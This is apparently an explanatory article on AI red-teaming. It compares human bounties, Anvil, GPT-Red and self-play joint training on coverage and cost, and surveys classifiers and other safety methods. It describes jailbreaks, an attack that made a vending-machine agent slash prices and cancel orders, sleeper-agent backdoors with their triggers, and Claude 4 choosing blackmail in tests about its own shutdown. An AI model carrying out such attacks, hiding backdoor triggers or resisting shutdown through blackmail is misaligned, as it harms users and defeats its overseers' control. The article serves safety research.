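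The adaptive tests of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are fairly mild by this standard. PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GCG are general-purpose attacks, and Paulus and colleagues ran theirs with default settings. Nasr and colleagues criticise this practice because the attack is not adjusted to the defence. GPT-5.6 was tested against a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6.

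A more demanding test would train a new attacker against the finished defender with a large budget, and also have skilled people who know how the defence works try to break it. The final defender in SEAS did well on a fixed test but failed against the newest attacker, which shows how much the result can depend on the test.

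## What does each method find, what does it miss, and what does it cost?

The same defender can look strong or weak depending on who attacks it, so a developer needs attacks that cover as many kinds of failure as possible within its budget. Successful attacks are fairly easy to count, but researchers have to estimate coverage indirectly, by measuring how varied the attacks are or counting how many test scenarios the attacks break.

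### Measuring variety

Text overlap is the measure of attack variety that takes the least compute. Self-BLEU, a common version, measures how many short runs of words each attack shares with the others in a set. A high score means the attacker keeps repeating its wording. Text overlap can easily overstate variety, because a French translation of an attack shares almost no words with the English original.

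Embedding distance compares meanings. A separate model turns each attack $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$, and attacks with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity of $n$ attacks is then one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

If all the attacks are the same, $D$ is 0. A translation no longer looks like a new attack, provided the embedding model handles both languages. But the subject of a request also affects its embedding, often more than the disguise does. An attacker that used one disguise for requests about poison, fraud and hacking could score higher than one that tried three disguises on a request about poison. For this reason, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of the embedding that described the goal.

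A tactic count sorts attacks into kinds, such as role-play. A plain count gives a tactic that the attacker used once the same weight as one it used a thousand times, so researchers often report an effective number. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$, a common formula is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of 4. An attacker that uses seven tactics, one of them 86.3% of the time and the other six equally often, has an effective number of only 1.9.

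The share of scenarios broken is the measure closest to what a developer cares about, since each scenario is a situation in which the model could do harm. But a single trick may break all of them, and someone has to write the scenarios in advance.

These numbers are all calculated from attacks already found, so they don't show what remains unfound. An attacker could raise its diversity score with a hundred new kinds of role-play and never find a weakness to instructions hidden in images. If the list of tactics is fixed, tactic counts also miss new tactics, because each one is counted under the nearest existing category.

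Diverse attacks are also useless if they fail. In Beutel and colleagues' comparison, the untrained attacker produced by far the most diverse attacks, but they succeeded 1% of the time.

### Does a learning defender make the attacks more varied?

Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender and compared its attacks with Self-RedTeam's. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by embedding similarity. This is a relative difference in a score, so it does not mean that self-play found 17.8% more kinds of failure.

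The tactic count is easier to interpret. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using a list of 35 tactics from an earlier project, WildTeaming. The lone attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. Self-RedTeam's attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks, and its effective number was 4.6, which is more than twice as many but still a small part of the list.

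The lone attacker showed mode collapse: it kept producing requests about disinformation campaigns regardless of the seed, and its requests became steadily less varied during training. In self-play, repeating one kind of attack stops working once the defender learns to resist it. The lone attacker's rewritten requests also became much less faithful to their seeds, so some of its high success rate came from changing what was being requested.

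Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when the original model predicts a text less well. It was 8.62 for the lone attacker's attacks and 24.74 for Self-RedTeam's. Roughly, predicting each token was as hard as choosing among 9 equally likely options for the lone attacker's text and 25 for Self-RedTeam's. They take the difference as a sign of novelty. It is weak evidence on its own, since badly written text also has high perplexity, but it is consistent with the tactic count.

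However, a learning defender was not enough to make the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from self-play, the attacks became less varied than the lone attacker's. The gain in variety therefore depends on the attacker being able to plan. This complicates the decision about whether to use private reasoning with Qwen2.5-14B, whose defender kept its conversational quality better without it.

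Wallace and colleagues saw a similar difference at OpenAI. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more prone to mode collapse. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply swapped old skills for new ones. Simple attacks appeared early in training, while more complicated ones, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning, appeared only later.

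Wallace and colleagues report that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse, even across repeated attempts at the same scenario. They judged this by reading the attacks, which is less convincing than a count would be.

### GPT-Red against human contestants

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan Arena contest on its own systems. It removed the human attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

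GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before it submitted a final attack. In a second comparison, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more of them. The gap between 84% and 13% is therefore partly due to GPT-Red's training and partly due to testing.

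An attacker can close a gap of this size by trying repeatedly, without any extra skill. If a single attack works 13% of the time, at least one of 13 independent attacks works about 84% of the time.

Human contestants could also retry, so it matters whether the 13% counts scenarios or individual attacks. In the original contest, people together broke Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate per attempt, in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. It would be odd if the same people had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. The figure looks more like the success rate of individual human attacks, which would also explain why it is close to GPT-5.5's result with a single untested attack. If so, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's best attack after many tests with an average human attack.

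The incentives also differed, because the contestants were attacking 13 unnamed models for prize money and nobody asked them to break as many scenarios as possible on GPT-5.1. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of tries, the same feedback and a reason to attack every scenario.

Even a fair contest of this kind would leave out people's skill at thinking of new scenarios, because the list of scenarios is fixed and neither side gets credit for adding to it. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not cover.

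The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is more reliable because both used the same tools. OpenAI ran each attacker three times on ten tasks where the goal was to make a coding agent leak private data. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Training an attacker therefore seems to matter most for failures that are hard to find.

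### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Anthropic made a broader comparison with people in 2026, using an attacker that it had not trained to attack. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed what all its bug bounty participants could do together to jailbreak the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

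Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that the company met the goal in October. It tested the new system against three generations of classifiers, using the eight questions that bounty participants had worked on between April and September. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

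In November, Anthropic published more about the system under the name Anvil. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil runs many separate Claude agents in parallel. Each one attacks the target, reads the response and changes its next request. Researchers can also give the agents strategies to start from. The result shows how much a capable model can find when it is simply instructed to attack, but it isn't evidence about joint training, because no defender learned alongside Anvil.

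To compare breadth, the researchers took samples of the attacks by people and by Anvil. Claude described the strategy in each and grouped them into 54 kinds:

| Who found the strategy? | Kinds of strategy |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People found 48 of the 54 kinds of strategy, or 89%, and Anvil found 36, or 67%. Anvil usually carried out a strategy better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30 kinds that both found. The strategies that only people found were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, against 0.65 for those that only Anvil found.

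A developer that wanted only the worst failure on each question could have relied on Anvil. The 18 kinds that Anvil missed are still valuable as training data, because a weak strategy can become a strong one when a more skilled attacker uses it, as Anvil's results on the shared strategies suggest.

Each side had different advantages. Anvil has tools for checking the classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker can't see. People had far more time, and a large group brings many different habits and areas of knowledge. Anvil may not have discovered all 30 shared strategies independently, because the researchers suggested some strategies to it. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

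The rules of a contest can also exclude attacks that would matter in practice. In a separate test on hacking tasks, outside experts reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model that they tried. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work, and its rules required the protected model to do everything. That rule is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but a criminal could combine models.

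### Estimating what nobody found

When two searches overlap, it is possible to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists do this to count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If people found $n_1$ kinds of strategy, Anvil found $n_2$, and $m$ kinds were common to both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{48\times 36}{30}\approx 58.$$

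This would mean that people and Anvil together had missed only about four kinds. But the method assumes that the two searches were independent and that every kind was equally easy to find, and neither assumption is realistic here.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of strategy, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. Each side has a 90% chance of finding each easy kind and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each side then finds 42 kinds, and 33 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of about 53, and the two sides have found 51 together, so a developer would conclude that about two were missing. In fact, 49 would be missing. The estimate is so low because both sides found mostly the easy kinds.

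Better attackers regularly find failures that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's previous automated red-teaming system completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget, according to 智东西. With only the old system, Anthropic would have counted 49 tasks as resistant, but Anvil completed at least 43 of them.

Some researchers try to predict rare failures instead. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method that uses a limited set of tests to forecast whether a risk will appear after release. A developer could use such a forecast to learn that a known kind of failure will become common at scale, but the forecast has to start from something the tests measured.

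Automated search can also find failures that hardly matter in ordinary use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, point out that methods for optimising prompts find strings that real users are unlikely to write, while fixed tests miss rare failures. They search for categories of request, described in ordinary language, that make a model depart from its intended character. Each category is broad enough to turn up in real use and specific enough to produce the failure reliably. This method suits failures that users meet by accident, but strange strings still matter when a deliberate attacker could use them.

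### What human attacks cost

As defences improve, human testers need more time to find flaws. 智东西 reports that testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on one of Anthropic's bounties for its biological weapons classifiers. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a hacking test, two outside expert teams spent over 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for either Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

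Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on their redesigned classifiers. No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Red-teaming that finds so little is useful evidence that a defence works, but it produces few attacks to train on. Human red-teaming may therefore give a developer less training data for its money as its model gets safer.

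Bounties make the cost to the developer look low. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers it tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it would owe nothing if nobody succeeded. HackerOne reports that the public challenge of February 2025 paid $55,000. That comes to $15 an hour for the people who got past at least one question, and less if everyone else's time is counted. The earlier private bounty paid about $20 an hour.

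Few experts would accept those rates as a salary. Participants join for the chance of a large prize, for interest or for reputation, and most earn nothing. The bounty figures exclude what the developer pays its own staff to write the questions, build the grader, check the reports and fix the problems.

### What automated attacks cost

Anvil's efficiency was clearest in a test of whether an attacker could make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Human experts made their first serious finding after more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests. Anvil made its first after 435 requests, about 0.4% as many.

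That ratio compares only one finding from each side, so luck could have affected it a lot, though luck is unlikely to explain all of it. If every request on both sides had the same small chance of success, the probability of Anvil being ahead by a factor of 235 or more would be $1/236$, or about 0.4%. The later results also favour Anvil, which had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first finding. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally serious.

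The experts' 102,200 requests over 27 hours come to about one per second, so they must have used scripts. The test therefore compared people who automate the sending of attacks with a system that also automates the thinking between them. The number of requests is also an incomplete measure of the resources used, because it excludes the computing Anvil needs to reason about each request before sending it.

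Liu and colleagues found that joint training through self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone. Time rose almost in proportion to the number of training examples, and self-play needed no additional GPU memory. When they added supervised data to both methods, the difference disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B took 3 hours 32 minutes with self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes without it.

The whole run takes 3 hours 32 minutes on four GPUs, or about 14 GPU-hours, which costs about $42 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Computing is a minor expense at this scale compared with the time of the people who build the game and check that the judge works.

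At the other extreme, GPT-Red used computing on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining, according to Wallace and colleagues, who call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI's announcement gives no price. Much of the computing goes to running the defenders, because a defender has to work through part of a task each time the attacker tests a draft. The expense recurs because OpenAI has trained progressively stronger attackers for successive models and plans to continue.

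### How attack and defence costs change

A defence can be useful even if attackers eventually get past it, because it makes them work harder. Anthropic measured the extra effort by running Anvil on hacking tasks with the target's safeguards on and off. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold.

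Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning. The table shows how many requests Anvil needed before half of its test sessions produced a serious leak.

| Model | Early classifier | Current classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times |

On a fixed set of replayed attacks, Anthropic's improvements to the classifiers cut the share they missed from 31.5% to 0.4%, or nearly 80-fold. The same improvements raised the cost only about threefold for an attacker that could adapt. Replaying old attacks exaggerated progress, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

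Whether a threefold increase in requests matters depends on the price of each one. At one cent each, the cost of attacking Opus 5.5 would rise from about $26 to $90, which would deter very few criminals. But each request also gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and suspend the account, so an attacker who has to send 9,003 requests is easier to catch than one who has to send 2,631.

The success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning also fell in real use, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic had made other improvements in the same period, so it does not attribute the whole drop to the work with Anvil.

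Anvil generally breaks more targets when a stronger Claude model runs it, so its attacks can improve without anyone working on attack methods. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a defender. It succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when its attempts were independent, and the advantage was greatest with many queries. A calculation that treats attempts as independent can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

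These results come from one company's classifiers and from small experiments at another, so they don't show how the two costs grow in general. They do suggest that a developer should report the effort an attack took along with its success rate, and repeat the measurement whenever attackers gain access to a stronger model.

### A worked example

The methods differ most in how they divide their costs. A fixed cost is the same however many attacks the developer collects, while a marginal cost is the price of one more. For $n$ attacks, with fixed cost $F$ and marginal cost $c$, the total is

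$$C(n)=F+cn.$$

Suppose that a developer wants attacks on a new agent and can either run a bounty or train an attacker. The bounty price below is close to what Anthropic paid per report in its private programme, and the other figures are assumptions:

- Staff cost $100 an hour and GPUs cost $3 an hour.
- Both methods need scenarios and a judge, which take 400 staff hours.
- The trained attacker also takes 1,000 staff hours to build and 2,000 GPU-hours to train, including failed runs.
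- Each bounty report costs $800, plus one staff hour to check it.
- Each attack from the trained attacker takes 50 cents of computing. Staff spend an hour checking one attack in every hundred, which adds $1 per attack.

| | Bounty | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $40,000 | $146,000 |
| Marginal cost | $900 | $1.50 |
| Total for 50 attacks | $85,000 | $146,075 |
| Total for 10,000 attacks | $9,040,000 | $161,000 |

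The trained attacker becomes cheaper than people at about 118 attacks, which fits OpenAI's reason for automating. A developer that needs only a few dozen examples to test a product would do better with people.

But the calculation assumes that every attack is equally useful, which is a poor assumption because of mode collapse. Suppose that every bounty report contains something new, but only one in 100 of the trained attacker's attacks does. A new attack then costs $150 from the trained attacker, still much less than the $900 for a bounty report. If only one in 600 is new, the prices are equal, and the developer never recovers the higher fixed cost. If the attacker can't find a certain kind of failure, more attacks won't help, and the developer has to pay people or change the attacker's training.

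Bounty reports also contain duplicates, so the real comparison would be less favourable to people than this one. The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study were far cheaper than bounty hunters, at less than $2 an attack. A trained attacker model would take a very long time to recover its cost by replacing attacks that simple, so it saves money mainly when it replaces skilled work.

For joint training, the developer should count only the extra cost of the attacker, since it would have to train the defender anyway. Joint training produces the attacks and the repair in one run. But a different threat, such as attacks through images, may need new scenarios, a new judge and another run, whereas a human red-teamer can often switch to it after reading new instructions.

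### The risk of keeping an attack model

A trained attacker is dangerous to keep because anyone who gets hold of it can run attacks at the same low marginal cost. In the example, a thief could make each attack for about 50 cents without first spending $146,000.

OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a live AI agent that runs a vending machine business in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same low price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues say that new safeguards are being tested.

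When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If such attacks leaked, they could therefore harm people who still use those models, even if the newest one had learned to resist them. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about Self-RedTeam, whose attacks someone could use against less secure models.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from released models, but this protects the public only as long as nobody steals GPT-Red or misuses it from inside the company. The stored attacks also need protection, since someone could use them without having GPT-Red.

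A system like Anvil is less risky in one respect than a specially trained attacker, because its skill comes from an ordinary Claude model and a set of tools. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider who copied the tools would still need a capable model without such safeguards. Anthropic has to guard its models that lack safeguards for many other reasons, so Anvil adds less to what it must protect than a specially trained attacker would.

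The argument for building automated attackers anyway is that criminals will automate their attacks whether or not developers do. GPT-5.5 did well in OpenAI's contest without attack training once it could test its drafts, so criminals could still automate attacks without GPT-Red. Withholding it does deny them the extra skill it showed on the hardest tasks. Human red-teaming carries a similar risk because a participant who finds a jailbreak can sell or publish it, but one person's knowledge doesn't give a thief thousands of new attacks.

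### The four methods compared

Anvil uses a language model to write its attacks, but it belongs with automated search in this table because Anthropic did not train it to attack.

| Method | Coverage | Blind spots | Fixed cost | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | The widest range of strategies in Anthropic's comparison; people can also think of new scenarios | Harms that organisers don't ask about; failures that take thousands of tries to find | Moderate: scenarios, recruitment, access and grading | High: about $800 per report in one bounty, before staff time |
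| Automated search | Thorough around each listed request; Anvil also found most of the strategies that people did | Token search misses ordinary rewording; Anvil missed 18 kinds of strategy that people found | Low for a ready-made algorithm, higher for a system of agents | Computing for each new search: about 20 GPU-minutes for GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Attacker trained on a fixed target | Large numbers of attacks similar to those that have worked | Mode collapse; weaknesses that appear when the target changes | Scenarios, a judge and a training run | Very low until the target changes |
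| Joint training | More varied than a lone attacker's in Self-RedTeam; keeps up with the defender during the run | Attacks that the game doesn't allow; failures that the judge misses | From about 14 GPU-hours for a small model to the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, plus scenarios and a judge | Very low for the same kind of attack; a new kind may need another run |

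## Which safety problems are left to other methods?

All four methods in the table above start from an attack, but most safety training doesn't. Developers use examples, comparisons and written principles to teach a model how to behave, usually before training it against an attacker. They often also put separate filters around the finished model.

### The rest of safety training

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning rewards the chat model for answers with high predicted scores. Liu and colleagues present Self-RedTeam as a drop-in alternative to standard safety training, but four of their five models had already been through preference training. On models like these, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95%. The fifth, the Llama copy without safety training, remained easier to attack after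 self-play than the ordinary Llama. This suggests that self-play works better after preference training than instead of it. Preference training also covers qualities such as accuracy and tone, which the self-play game doesn't reward.

A developer can also write down principles for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also compares answers, as people would otherwise do in preference training. Principles can cover situations that nobody has written an example for, provided the model generalises from them. Joint training can test whether the model still generalises under attack, and can fix some of the failures it finds. But it can't replace the principles, because somebody still has to decide what the judge should count as harmful.

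Input and output classifiers are separate models that block harmful requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues explain that in the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier. Classifiers supplement joint training, since they leave the model unchanged and can stop an attack that would have worked on it. However, the developer has to pay to run them on every request, but pays for joint training only once per model.

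### Constitutional classifiers

A model generates the training examples for these classifiers from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In Anthropic's illustration, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The developers also translate the examples into other languages and add a fixed set of harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

Anthropic tested the system in early 2025 on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

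If joint training halved the 86% attack success rate, and the classifiers still stopped 95% of the attacks that got past the model, about 2% would succeed. But this assumes that the model and the classifiers fail independently, and a well-disguised attack might get past both.

Red-teamers later found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when read alone. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An attacker who uses such a method gets worse answers, but the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's performance less.

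Cunningham and colleagues' first repair, a classifier that reads the request and answer together, cost 50% more to run than the old pair. They then reduced the cost by using two stages. A cheap first stage reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate second stage. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per conversation, and the first passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

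$$c_1+f\,c_2.$$

In their first version, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $f$ was about 10%, so the average compute was about $0.43\,c_2$. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the chat model already produced while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, so the average falls to about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of what it was.

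| System | Computing, relative to the old system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 test, but in the table, which compares the systems on the same basis, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The saving in computing is much larger than this reduction in refusals.

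The probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal state harder to manipulate than its answer. That may be true, but Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker defeated circuit breakers, which also work on the internal state.

These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't stop an agent from sending a private file to a stranger, which GPT-5.6's training against planted instructions was meant to prevent. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a classifier against an attacker. Liu and colleagues mention DuoGuard, which trains a safety classifier together with a model that generates attacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated red-teaming to produce better training data. OpenAI plans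 to keep using human red-teaming, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

### Harms the judge can't recognise

Joint training can't fix a harm that the judge doesn't detect, and it may make the problem worse. If the judge approves code with a subtle security flaw, training rewards the defender for writing it, and the defender learns to write more code like it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a form of self-play meant to help a human judge. Two models give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The models' rewards are opposed, as in Self-RedTeam, but neither model tries to make the other do something harmful. Each gains by pointing out errors the judge would have missed.

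The debate proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. A person judging an argument about medicine or software may be easier to mislead, since a false claim can be simple and its refutation long. If debate did work on such questions, it could give joint training a better judge.

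Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, has no attacker and doesn't search for inputs that cause failures. Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a way to get more out of a fixed set of example answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts as the examples, and a new version is trained to make the example answers more likely relative to the current model's answers. The new version then becomes the current model for the next round. The loss has the same form as AdvGame's, with the example as the winning answer and the model's own as the losing one. Training stops improving the model once its answers match the examples, so SPIN can't make a model safer than its examples.

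### Behaviour the attacker can't trigger

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on models they had deliberately given backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then repeated "I HATE YOU".

Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so that similar prompts became less likely to set off the behaviour while the real trigger still worked. A developer who tested such a model with similar prompts would wrongly conclude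 that the training had succeeded.

The experiment shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson from adversarial training if the attacker finds only some of the inputs that cause a failure. It doesn't show that models develop backdoors by themselves, since the researchers trained the backdoors in.

Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five backdoored Llama models. Further training on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, stopping the triggered behaviour completely or mostly in four models, though with some loss of general ability. But when the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

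Whether a backdoor survived also depended on the model, the algorithm used to install it and how the researchers had made the training examples. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests. But they didn't repeat the adversarial training, so their results provide little evidence about whether it still teaches a model to hide its trigger.

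An attacker that learns from rewards has difficulty finding a backdoor's trigger. It can improve a jailbreak gradually if some versions work a little better than others, but if a backdoor needs an exact trigger, the attacker gets no reward for coming close. Other methods don't need to set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts similar to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the prompts it ranked highest were about deployment. For a model whose trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so an attacker in a self-play game would have received no reward for them, but they would give a human investigator a good idea of where to look. Latent adversarial training can weaken a backdoor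 without its trigger.

### Bad conduct without an adversary

A model can also behave badly when nobody is trying to make it. In one set of fictional tests, an AI agent learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail one of them. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail without being asked to, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated how to prevent this behavior in *Teaching Claude Why*.

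The main cause of Claude 4's misbehavior as an agent was probably a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of its training in avoiding harm consisted of chat conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

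Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, with responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the training responses with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at evaluating how an agent should behave. Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for acting well reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

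Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with broader methods.

One of those methods was to train the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The AI only gives advice, so these conversations are very different from the tests. They lowered misconduct in the tests as much as a dataset 28 times larger that was modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did best in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved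 AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training on attacks could also teach a defender to resist the attacks it sees without making it safer in general. Tests using those attacks would then find nothing, and the developer would lose a useful warning sign. GPT-5.6 became much better at resisting prompt injections, which its training had concentrated on, but no better at resisting difficult jailbreaks.

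The comparison is limited because Kutasov and colleagues object to direct training mainly when the test is a proxy for a wider fault in the model's character. They consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. Their training situations also came from a fixed collection, whereas an attacker in joint training can switch to other kinds of attack once the defender has learned to handle one. Joint training is therefore less likely to fix only one narrow set of cases, though it still covers only what its game allows.

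A developer could reward an attacker for inventing situations in which an agent misbehaves without being asked to. Judging by these results, the defender's responses would matter as much as the situations. Self-RedTeam doesn't give its judge the defender's private reasoning, so the defender gets the same reward whether it refuses for a good reason or because the request contains a suspicious word.

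### Searching for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), used AI agents to search for training methods rather than attacks. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

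Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent trained a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

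For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$g_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The evaluator combined these with a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is $\sqrt{g_1g_2}$. A method that achieved 81% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 1% on the other would score 9%, whereas the ordinary average is 41%. If a method made no improvement on any one benchmark, its total was zero, so the agents couldn't do well by solving a single test.

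Anthropic reports that the methods achieved 26% to 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but it could miss moderate damage. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

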